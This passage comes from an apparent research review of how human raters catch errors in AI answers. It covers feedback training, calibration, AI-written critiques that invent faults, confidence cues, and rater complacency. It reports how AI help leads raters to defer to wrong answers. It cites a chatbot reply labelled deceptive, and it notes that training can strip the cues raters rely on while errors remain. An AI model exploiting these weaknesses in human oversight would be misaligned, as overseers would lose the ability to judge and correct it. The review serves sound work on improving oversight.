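Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference to whether students accepted its false claim. With feedback, students learned to resist an AI that had been wrong, but they also learned to trust one that had been right, and two-thirds of them then gave up a correct answer. Averaged across the two kinds of AI, students accepted the false claim 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without, so feedback had taught them which AI to trust but not how to recognise a false claim.

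This is a problem for rating operations because the models they work with are usually right. Raters who practise on a typical sample of one model's answers will mostly learn from the feedback that the model is reliable, which could make them more likely to approve its occasional errors.

These numbers may not apply to rating, because raters often judge a finished answer instead of arguing with a chatbot. Students who saw only a one-line recommendation accepted the false claim much less often. With feedback, they accepted it 25% of the time after a good record and 6% after a bad one. The students also had only four practice questions, which gave them little chance to learn what a false argument looks like. Longer practice might improve their judgement of individual claims.

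*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) offers some evidence that training can help raters catch an AI's errors. Novices learned to diagnose cancer, some of them with AI assistance. When they later worked with the AI, those who had trained with it followed its correct recommendations more closely. The result for wrong recommendations depended on the cutoff the researchers used to turn the AI's estimated probability of cancer into a recommendation. With a 95% cutoff, the novices who had trained with the AI overrode wrong recommendations significantly more often than the others, but with another cutoff there was no difference.

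*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that feedback can also teach people to recognise machine-written text, but a rater needs to know whether a text is correct, whoever wrote it.

Crowdsourcing platforms have long trained workers on questions with known answers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes systems that give workers feedback on such questions, warn them when their accuracy is low, and block them if it stays low. It also cites evidence that the choice of training examples can bias workers, a risk shared by tests in which the only planted errors are wrong dates.

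Showing raters examples similar to the item they are rating could reduce this problem. In *DEXA* (Zlabinger, Sabou and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers labelled parts of medical texts. Those who saw similar passages that experts had already labelled reached an agreement of 0.68 with experts, compared with 0.40 in the control group. This works well for labelling because similar passages tend to need similar labels, but it may work less well for finding errors, since two answers about the same drug can contain different mistakes.

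### Calibrating raters

In a calibration session, raters judge the same items, compare their verdicts with a standard and discuss the differences. Published papers rarely mention this kind of training. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) found that only 11 of 74 machine-learning papers described training in which annotators could receive feedback or discuss the task. Some of the other teams may have trained their annotators without reporting it.

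Better evidence comes from research on how managers and assessors rate people's performance at work. One early method, rater error training, taught them to avoid common faults such as leniency. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamovlis, 1990) cites findings that the training introduced new biases, presumably because people who try not to be lenient can become too harsh. A warning about AI errors could affect raters similarly.

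Researchers then developed frame-of-reference training, which teaches all raters the same standard for each quality they rate. According to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), they proposed it because error training had produced inconsistent results. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, combined the available studies and found that the training improves accuracy. *Rater training* describes an experiment that separated the parts of such a course and used a more rigorous control group than earlier studies. In that experiment, repeated practice ratings improved accuracy.

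These findings support practising with a clear standard, but accuracy in this field usually means agreement with experts' ratings. Calibration can teach raters whether a nonexistent citation counts as a major or a minor error, but it may not help them discover that the citation doesn't exist. If the group settles verdicts by discussion, it may persuade the one rater who has found a mistake to change a correct verdict. The person running the session should therefore establish the right verdict from a source or a test beforehand, and show raters that evidence. Calibration, too, seems to lack a randomised test on errors in AI answers.

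### What to put in a course

A rating operation should probably spend little of its training time on how language models work and most of it on practising checks. For factual answers, raters can practise picking out the claims the answer depends on, searching for the question instead of the model's answer, and recording the source. For code, they can work out some unusual inputs before running the program. For an argument, they can write down its conclusion and at least one other explanation for the evidence. This exercise might have exposed the flaw in the bus-lane argument, but its value for raters is untested.

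The practice answers should come from several models of varying accuracy, with the model names hidden, so that raters can't succeed by learning which model to trust. Many of the answers should be correct, because raters also need to find out when they raise a false alarm. After each verdict, the trainer can show the source or test that settles it, so that the rater learns which check would have worked. The types of error should change from session to session.

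Raters also need enough time to use what they have learned. A course in checking would have done little to help the hurried crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment unless they had also been paid to work more slowly.

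## Helping raters with AI critiques, confidence cues and web search

A rating operation can also help raters while they work, for example by showing them an AI-written list of possible faults in an answer, a model's confidence score, or quotations from the web. Such help could make up for missing skill, since a rater who wouldn't have thought to test the year 2100 can still test it after seeing it suggested. But the help usually comes from a language model that makes confident errors of its own, so the rater has to judge the help as well as the answer.

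### Critics that look for bugs

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques that would help people judge answers. They also asked whether a model that can identify a poor answer can point out the flaw to a person.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) took up the idea at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic for code, from a model in the GPT-4 family. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer, and comments on what is wrong with each.

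The researchers needed programs with known bugs to train and test the critic. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors also ran an existing critic on each altered program and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both the critics and the researchers. A second test set contained natural errors that raters had already caught in ChatGPT's training data. These errors were less severe and easier to spot than the inserted bugs.

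One task in the paper asks for a function that opens only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass. For example, "/safedir-old" begins the same way. A rater who tested one file inside the folder and one somewhere completely different would have seen the right result both times.

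The researchers compared the critics with contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training ratings. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who compared critiques without knowing who had written them preferred the model-written ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. On natural errors, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time.

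McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews and found that they fell short mainly because contractors made fewer comments. The next reason was that contractors sometimes lacked specific knowledge, such as how a particular Python library behaves. Some of the bugs were also very hard to find.

Years of experience are therefore a weak safeguard on their own. These reviewers had far more time than most raters get, and they still missed bugs that a 2024 model found. But the study included no beginners, so it can't show that experience made no difference. Its explanations suggest that what a programmer has worked on matters more than how long they have worked, and that some reviewers stop looking too soon. Training could perhaps correct the second problem. McAleese and colleagues also thought some people could surely have outperformed the models of the time, but such people are presumably harder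 to find now.

In another experiment, critiques didn't significantly help contractors judge solutions to very difficult programming problems. The contractors saw two solutions to a problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs, and the critic, which wrote only one critique per solution, couldn't spot the bugs that remained. A critic about as capable as the model it checks may miss the same errors as the rater.

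### Real faults and invented ones

AI critics also overstate problems and report ones that don't exist. CriticGPT identified the real security problem in the "/safedir" program, but it also objected that the program opened files only for reading, which the researchers cite as an overstated issue. In its critique of an encryption program, CriticGPT invented at least one bug.

McAleese and colleagues gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a first draft to see whether they could filter out the invented and trivial faults it reported. The contractors often deleted comments but less often added their own. Their edited critiques covered more of the serious problems than critiques by contractors working alone. They also contained fewer invented and trivial faults than CriticGPT's critiques, though more than those by unaided contractors. But they were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so the contractors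 did little to find what it had missed.

The researchers could also make the critic write longer or shorter critiques. When it wrote longer ones, it caught more real bugs but also invented more, much as raters do when they lower their criterion for flagging. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would produce the best training data, and they didn't test whether catching more bugs leads to a better model. They warn that a critic could remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which RLHF could amplify like any other habit that raters share.

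Invented faults matter more in ordinary rating work than in these tests, where every program contained a bug. In ordinary work, most answers may be correct, and a critic that always finds something to say would then mostly raise false alarms. A further experiment gives some idea of how often false alarms occur. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they rated them similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

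That makes a critic look useful for choosing which approved answers to check again. But comparing the two percentages doesn't fairly measure how much the critiques helped reviewers, because the critic had also selected the answers in the first group. Nobody independently verified which problems were real, and some contractors may simply have believed a persuasive critique. Even by the contractors' verdicts, about three-quarters of the critic's reports did not reveal a serious problem.

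Raters need to be able to reject such reports. *MQM Re-Annotation*, in which translation experts reviewed earlier error marks, tested this by planting false marks among the real ones. A minority of the raters kept the false marks. Most people who know the material can evidently dismiss a false mark, but an operation that uses critiques should find out which of its raters can't. Those raters will penalise good answers whenever the critic reports an error that isn't there, and the extra errors they mark could make them look unusually thorough.

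Otherwise competent people also find critiques hard to judge. McAleese and colleagues' contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no description of a known bug. They agreed considerably more when they had one, but nobody can give them one in normal rating work.

### Help that makes raters agree with the model

Average accuracy can hide how help affects raters' ability to catch errors. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help on 3,957 questions. Some asked for facts, while others asked whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe task. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Three people answered each question without help and three with each kind of help, and the researchers used the most common answer from each group of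 three.

For the first kind of help, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote up to three candidate answers with a short argument for each. The model had ranked the candidates, but raters saw them in random order and weren't told how confident the model was in each. For the second, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split each question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

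The researchers also had each model answer all the questions by itself, so they could calculate two scores for the raters. Accuracy when the model is wrong is the share of questions the model got wrong that the raters got right. Accuracy when the model is right is the same share for questions the model got right. The table's figures for this second score are derived from other figures in the paper.

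| | Accuracy when the model is wrong | Accuracy when the model is right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% |

Suppose there are 1,000 questions. Sonnet gets about 347 of them wrong, and raters without help answer about 127 of those correctly. With Sonnet's candidates, they answer only about 71 correctly. They make up for most of this loss by answering about 48 more questions correctly among those Sonnet gets right. Overall accuracy therefore barely changes, so looking at it alone would miss that the help removed more than 40% of the cases in which people could have corrected the model.

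An operation pays people to catch the model's errors, because another correct verdict adds little when the model is right. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlapped more with each other than with those of unaided people, so a second AI model can't fully replace an independent human judgement.

Raters favoured Sonnet's first choice even when they couldn't see the ranking. Shi and colleagues looked at questions where Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right. Among raters who picked one of the candidates, only 11% picked the right one on questions about deceptive messages, and 16% on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. Perhaps the arguments for the wrong answers were more convincing.

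In one example, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend". The chatbot chose an answer that made sense only if the user was male. When the user then asked for a definitive answer about their gender, the chatbot replied that it had no information. The reference label for this reply is "deceptive", and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet argued that the reply was truthful and offered the correct reading only as an alternative. Two of the three raters who saw both arguments chose the wrong one. Each of Sonnet's sentences may have seemed reasonable to a rater who didn't compare the chatbot's two replies.

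The effects varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently. But on factual questions that call for a web search, Sonnet's candidates, which it wrote without a search engine, lowered accuracy by 26 points. Raters may have chosen a candidate instead of looking up the answer, although nobody recorded whether they searched.

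Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational because they collected the judgements in separate studies and can't show that they assigned people to those studies at random. Only 11 people made all the unaided judgements about household robots, compared with 43 who had Gemini's help. Differences between the groups could explain part of the results. However, if one group had been more able, it should have done better both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Raters with help did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, which looks more like deference. The models' separate answers also didn't always match the advice raters saw, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

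People showed no such loss on the low-confidence questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, described earlier. Seeing two candidate answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain may be due to chance. Their accuracy had less room to fall, because they got so few of the questions right without help. But in both studies, the reliable benefit came from adopting the model's correct answers.

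Splitting a question into parts can also hide what the rater is supposed to judge. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, splitting questions helped with reading comprehension and with facts people could look up, but not at all with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model would produce smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so a rater could answer them all correctly and still miss any deception.

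### Evidence without a verdict

Raters seem to do better when the AI gathers evidence and leaves the conclusion to them. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI at Google DeepMind to fact-check sentences written by Gemini. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

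The fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters recruited through Prolific. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers therefore focused on whether it could help people with these sentences.

They split raters into ten groups. One worked without the fact-checker, and the other nine saw different parts of its output. All could do their own research online. The table shows how often raters in four of the groups were right about the 280 sentences.

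| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was correct | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |
| The same with a confidence score | 84% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Search results and quotations were the only help that significantly improved accuracy overall. They helped when the AI's verdict would have been correct and did no harm when it would have been wrong, perhaps because an AI can find useful evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they gained more if these were right but did worse than unaided people if they were wrong, despite several warnings in the interface that the information could be misleading.

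A list of search results without selected quotations made no difference. Everyone could already search the web, so raters seem to have benefited from having the relevant passages picked out. For an operation whose raters check dates and names, providing such passages looks like a cheap way to save them time.

The experiment tested help only on sentences where the fact-checker was unsure, which leaves an important gap in the evidence on confident errors. When a fact-checker is confidently wrong, it may have found several websites that repeat the same mistake, and quotations from those sites could well mislead a rater. Shi and colleagues also recommend testing this kind of evidence on confidently wrong answers, since a system that sends people only the doubtful cases would never show them such answers.

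### Arguments for both sides, and research afterwards

Showing raters the case against an answer might protect them from a one-sided argument. Recchia and colleagues tried this with 192 people, who each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could discuss each question with an AI model whose answer was right for three of the four. Half first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

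The arguments made no significant difference to accuracy overall. Participants who read them were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the AI alone. When the AI was wrong, however, those who had read both arguments were more accurate. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Readers of both arguments also moved less towards the AI's answer, which suggests that the opposing argument reduced the AI's influence.

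Jain and colleagues tested something similar in their fact-checking experiment by showing one group two full analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. These raters were not misled when the AI's verdict was wrong, but they also gained nothing when it was right. They may have ignored the analyses because they contradicted each other. Opposing arguments are probably more useful for protecting raters against persuasive reasoning than for establishing facts.

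Searching the web doesn't necessarily protect people from being misled once they have read a persuasive answer. In Recchia and colleagues' other experiment, described earlier, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes on each question and became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. They may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any part of an answer.

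In the end, they were right 73% to 74% of the time, slightly less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer without doing any research. Ten other people who never saw GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%. Two of these ten did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two did worse than nearly all. The group was too small to show that people research better without an AI's answer, but its results don't suggest that reading the answer first helped.

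This seems to contradict Jain and colleagues' finding that search results helped raters. Their raters received quotations relevant to a single sentence, while the freelancers had to find their own evidence about specialised questions. The freelancers had also read a full argument for one answer before they started, and pages that confirm most of an argument can make all of it seem sound. No experiment has tested the effect of each difference separately.

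Raters have to see the reply they are judging, but an operation could have them look up the answer to a factual question before they open it. This would be too slow for a reply with thirty claims, though it might suit short replies that can be judged on one fact.

### Confidence and accuracy cues

Raters could use a confidence score to decide where to spend their time. A score based on the model's repeated attempts can reveal uncertainty that assertive wording hides, but it is much less useful when the model makes the same mistake every time.

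The area under the curve, described earlier for raters, can also measure how well a confidence score separates a model's correct answers from its wrong ones (0.5 is chance). In Shi and colleagues' study, it was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. Stated confidence was therefore informative, but many wrong answers still had high scores. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, every method of measuring the model's confidence scored about 0.5 on questions about deception, where a warning would have been especially useful.

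People may also make less effort when the AI's confidence score is high. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026), participants gave AI predictions too little weight overall, partly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but they also made less effort when the AI was confident. Such a rater might ignore good advice on doubtful claims and fail to check a confident error. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score did worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong, although these confidence scores were all fairly low.

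*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, found that cues about accuracy raised diagnostic performance by 7.6 percentage points. The cues therefore provided a benefit that training alone hadn't. Physicians without training might have gained more from the cues, or might not have known how to use them.

The physicians were diagnosing patients and could respond to a warning by relying on their own medical knowledge. Raters working outside their field have less knowledge to rely on. For them, a low confidence score is useful mainly as a prompt to look for a source, and they should probably be given time to do so. A high score is riskier because it gives them a reason to stop checking. An operation could show only the low scores, but raters would soon learn that a missing score meant a high one.

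### When help can replace training

Help can substitute for training when it gives raters something they lack and can quickly check. A rater who has never used a Python library can still run the input that a critique says will crash the program, and one who doesn't know which websites to search can still check a date against a quotation from a museum's history of the canal. Neither needs a long course, because they can check the evidence without trusting the AI.

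This kind of help may become less useful as raters gain experience. Jain and colleagues later repeated their experiment with people from the same pool, who by then had more practice checking facts. Unaided accuracy on all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations, which had helped most in the earlier round, no longer made a significant difference on sentences where the AI was unsure. Raters who saw the fact-checker's full output, including its verdicts and confidence score, were now significantly less accurate than those who worked without it.

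Practice may have taught people to find the evidence for themselves, but the better raters may also have been more likely to stay in the pool, and the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to practise. Whatever the cause, help that suits new raters may hold them back once they have more experience, so an operation should test it again as its raters improve.

Critiques and verdicts, in contrast, create a need for new training. Raters must learn to reject invented faults, even expert-sounding ones, and to keep looking for errors after checking every fault the critique lists. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study were much better at rejecting invented faults than at finding errors the critique had missed. Practice sessions could therefore include some critiques that report only invented faults and others that miss the one serious error.

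Raters could also record a verdict before they open the AI's help. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this, based on earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to think first. It takes longer, and some raters may enter a careless first verdict because they know they can change it. But the operation would keep an independent judgement, and it could measure how often raters abandoned a correct verdict after seeing the AI's help.

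For the same reason, anyone who introduces AI help should measure rater accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. If raters improve only when the AI is right, using its verdicts directly could have achieved much of the same improvement, and the raters would still be approving errors they were hired to catch.

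## What long experience of rating does to error detection

Someone who has rated chatbot answers for two years has judged thousands of them, usually without learning which judgments were wrong. This experience could affect error detection in three ways. Raters may learn where models tend to go wrong, such as in citations or arithmetic, and check those places first. They may come to associate certain features of style or format with errors, and flag answers that have them without checking the content. Or they may check less, because most of the answers they check turn out to be right.

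Speed doesn't distinguish the three, but an operation could tell them apart by planting errors in answers of varied style over several months.

| | Learning where models err | Learning surface cues | Checking less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in a style raters find suspicious | Hit rate rises | Hit rate rises | Hit rate falls |
| The same errors in another style | Hit rate rises | No gain | Hit rate falls |
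| Correct answers in the suspicious style | No extra false alarms | More false alarms | Fewer false alarms |
| Searches and tests | Focus on risky claims | Become rarer | Become rarer |
| After an update that changes the model's style | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Little change |

Veterans may catch more errors than newcomers only because weak raters left early, even if nobody improved. Following the same raters over time avoids this problem, but the model also changes. If these raters catch fewer errors than they did a year ago, and newcomers judging the same answers in the same week also catch fewer than last year's newcomers did, the errors have probably become harder to catch.

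No published study appears to have tracked paid raters' accuracy on planted errors over months of work, or measured how fatigue and length of service affect it. Companies that employ raters may well have this data. For now, the evidence comes from short experiments on related tasks and from research on people who monitor machines.

### Learning to recognise machine-written text

Researchers have studied learned cues by asking people to tell machine-written text from human writing. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave crowd workers stories, news articles and recipes written by people or by GPT-3, a 2020 model. Untrained workers identified the author correctly 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. In a sample of their explanations, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or tone, and 25% concerned content. Some workers took features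 such as spelling mistakes or formality as evidence of a human author, while others took the same features as evidence of a machine.

Other workers first received a few minutes of one of three kinds of training. Accuracy was 52% after written advice on what to look for, 55% after three practice texts with explained answers, and 53% after three side-by-side comparisons. Only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference, and only when the researchers combined all three genres. The practice texts changed what workers looked at much more than how often they were right, doubling the share of reasons that concerned content to 50%.

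Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Real or Fake Text?*, studied longer practice. University students played a game in which a passage began with human writing and usually switched to a language model's text partway through. They read one sentence at a time, stopped when they thought the switch had happened, and then saw whether a person or the model had written each sentence. One group earned a fixed amount of course credit for half an hour of play. The other group earned credit in proportion to its score and received a detailed guide with examples of models' errors.

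Scores rose with practice in the second group (a correlation of 0.42) but not in the first (−0.06). Both groups saw the right answers, so feedback alone didn't produce improvement here. The guide, the reward or both may have led to the second group's improvement. The second group also had reason to play longer, since full credit required 500 points and players earned about two in an average round. The groups came from two sections of a course, so they may have differed from the start.

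*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* offers a cleaner test of feedback because the researchers randomly chose who received it. Each of 254 Czech speakers saw 17 pairs of passages and tried to tell which passage was by a person and which was by GPT-4o. Those who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others, and only the group with feedback improved during the session. Participants without feedback were much more likely to be right when they found the human passage easier to read, apparently because they took easy reading as a sign of a human author. Feedback weakened this habit but didn't eliminate it. A few people without feedback were wrong most of the time, probably because they kept following a mistaken rule.

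Some people seem to learn good cues without formal feedback. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had nine freelancers judge 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is a d′ of about 0.1. The five who often used them for writing flagged 93% of the machine-written articles and 3% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.3. These five then judged 240 more articles, and their majority verdict was wrong on one of the 300.

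Nine people are too few to show that using ChatGPT makes someone this good. The researchers found one outstanding judge among their first five recruits, then looked for four more people with similar backgrounds. All four also did well, which suggests the background matters, but these people may have been unusually attentive readers before they used a language model.

In the Czech experiment, people who used AI more often were no more accurate. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) also cites research in which greater exposure to a mix of human and AI content online didn't improve detection. The outstanding judge may have done better because they edited machine-written text every day, which takes closer reading than asking a chatbot questions or scrolling past its output. The Czech passages were also only about 100 words long, so readers had fewer clues than in a full article. Rating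 involves close reading too, so raters may well learn to recognise a model's style.

### Why spotting a machine is not spotting an error

Recognising machine-written text is of little direct use to raters, who already know that a model wrote the answers. They need to tell its wrong answers from its correct ones, and both may have the same style. An answer that wrongly dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1867 and one that correctly dates it to 1869 could both call the canal "a testament to human ingenuity", and a rater who penalised that phrase would mark both down.

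Russell and colleagues' expert judges mostly relied on such features, mentioning particular words in 53% of their explanations and sentence patterns in 36%. Russell and colleagues didn't investigate factual accuracy, because it didn't seem to be an important clue for the judges. Their study therefore doesn't show whether the judges were good at spotting false statements, but the judges could tell almost perfectly whether a human or an AI had written a text without checking its facts.

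Some checks can reveal both that a machine wrote a text and that the text contains an error. In Dugan and colleagues' game, a recipe might tell the cook to mix in cream although the ingredient list contained none. That is a mistake whoever wrote it, and players could find it by comparing the instructions with the ingredient list. When they flagged recipes as machine-written, 26% of their reasons concerned common sense, compared with 10% for news articles and stories. A rater who learned to make such comparisons could use them on text in any style. But raters in authorship studies get the same credit for recognising words that models use often, so a high score doesn't show which skill a person has learned.

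### When a cue stops working

Cues that worked on older models may mislead raters on newer ones. OpenAI released o1 while Russell and colleagues were running their study, so they also tested their five experts on articles by its o1-pro version. Four still caught at least 90% of them. The fifth had caught between 87% and 100% in earlier rounds but now caught 17%. This expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. The researchers then told the model to avoid the clues the experts had described, and the same expert caught none of its articles.

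Another expert relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses. On articles by Claude, a model this expert had never used, the hit rate fell from 97% to 80% and the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 30%. Teachers' expectations can mislead them in a similar way, according to earlier research described in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. Experienced teachers were slightly better than new ones at recognising machine-written essays among good essays, but they couldn't recognise them among weak ones, apparently because they didn't expect a model to write badly.

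In this invented example, a rater relies on a cue that becomes less useful. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and that the rater flags every answer that says "studies have shown" without naming a study. Before an update, the phrase appears in 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. After the update, it appears in only 15% of wrong answers, while the rate for correct ones stays at 10%. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

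| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with the phrase (of 200) | 120 | 30 |
| Correct answers with the phrase (of 800) | 80 | 80 |
| Chance that an answer with the phrase is wrong | 60% | 27% |
| Errors caught | 60% | 15% |
| All verdicts correct | 84% | 75% |

The rater's d′ falls from 1.53 to 0.25, although the rater works exactly as before. Approving everything unread would now give more correct verdicts (80%) than the rater does. A supervisor might not notice the decline, because the rater still flags 10% of correct answers. The total number of flags falls from 200 to 110, which could even make the model seem to have improved.

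The cue would do less damage if the rater used it only to decide which answers to check. After the update, fully checking the 110 answers with the phrase would still find 30 errors, a small advantage over the roughly 22 in a random 110. The other 170 errors would remain among the answers the rater didn't check.

Feedback could reveal the change fairly quickly, because about 12 of every 20 answers the rater flagged were wrong before the update and only five or six afterwards. Feedback on flagged answers would show the rater that the cue had become unreliable, but to learn which errors it missed, they would also need feedback on some of the wrong answers they had approved.

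Raters may make their own cues less useful, because their ratings help train the next model. Programs written by Wen and colleagues' RLHF-trained model, for example, contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first. If raters penalise a phrase that often accompanies errors, training can remove the phrase more easily than it can make the answers correct. The remaining errors will then lack the cue that experienced raters look for.

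### Checking less when most answers are right

Raters could miss more errors over time even if the model's style never changed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of people who work with automated systems. They found that people become complacent about an automated task when manual tasks compete for their attention. This happens to both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also concluded that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias.

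That last claim is too strong to apply directly to raters. The studies predate chatbots, and showing that experts are susceptible doesn't show that they are as susceptible as novices. "Simple practice" also differs from practice in which people regularly learn what they missed. Raters have no second task to distract them, although checking many claims under time pressure may divide their attention in a similar way.

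A newer review, *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), describes how AI's instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their thinking, so users, especially novices, tend to accept the answers. This could mean that experience gives some protection. But the review covers research on students and other users rather than professional raters, so it offers little evidence about raters in their second or third year.

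The rarity of errors can also make raters miss more of them, even if they read just as carefully. Suppose a rater wants to get as many verdicts right as possible, and counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. If p is the share of answers that are wrong, the best criterion under the bell-curve assumptions described earlier is:

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

The table applies this formula to a rater with a d′ of 1.53.

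| Share of answers that are wrong | Best criterion | Errors caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 78% | 22% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 44% | 5% |
| 5% | 1.92 | 12% | 0.4% |

The rater's ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones is the same in every row. But when errors are rare, a suspicious answer is more likely to be a correct one that looks odd, so the rater does better by approving it. If a model's error rate falls to 5%, this rater will miss 44 of the 50 errors in every 1,000 answers. That is fewer than the 111 missed at a 20% error rate, but it is a larger share of the errors, at 88%.

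Real raters won't follow the formula exactly, and they may not know how common errors are. But when Caruso and colleagues combined visual-search experiments, they found a shift in the same direction among radiologists and security officers as well as novices, so professional experience doesn't appear to remove the effect.

Raters could lose sensitivity as well. Someone searching an image has all the evidence in front of them, but a rater who stops looking up dates no longer has the evidence that would reveal a wrong one. Records of searches and test runs could separate the two problems. If raters search as much as before but flag fewer outputs, their criterion has probably risen. If they search less, they may be losing sensitivity too.

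An operation can counter a higher criterion by making missed errors count for more. If it treats a missed error as k times as bad as a false alarm, the formula becomes:

c = ln((1 − p) / (k × p)) / d′

With a 5% error rate and k set to 19, the best criterion returns to 0, and the rater catches 78% of errors again. But in every 1,000 answers, the rater would flag about 211 correct ones to catch 39 errors. This makes sense only if someone else checks the flagged answers before the verdicts go into training. If a rater has stopped looking for evidence, changing the incentives helps only if it makes them start again.

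### Whether raters can notice their own decline

Raters who feel sure of their judgement may see no reason to change their habits. In Russell and colleagues' study, the four people who rarely or never used language models for writing did little better than guessing, but they rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. In the Czech experiment, participants without feedback were right less than half the time when they reported the highest confidence. Participants with feedback were right much more often when they reported the same confidence, so seeing the answers helped people judge both the texts and their own ability.

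Knowing about AI may not prevent overconfidence. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved logic problems with ChatGPT's help. They solved 13.0 out of 20 on average but thought they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7. In a second experiment, the researchers promised money for accurate estimates, but people using ChatGPT still overestimated their scores by 3.8 points.

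People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more. The correlations were 0.21 and 0.20 in the two experiments, so self-rated understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. These people weren't significantly better or worse at the problems. In the second experiment, their confidence was also a poorer guide to which of their answers were right.

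Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes one of the researchers as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The experiments don't show that AI literacy causes overconfidence. Participants rated their own knowledge, and people who overrate their knowledge may also overrate their performance. Self-rated practical skill with AI, which is perhaps closer to a rater's experience, had no significant relationship with overestimation.

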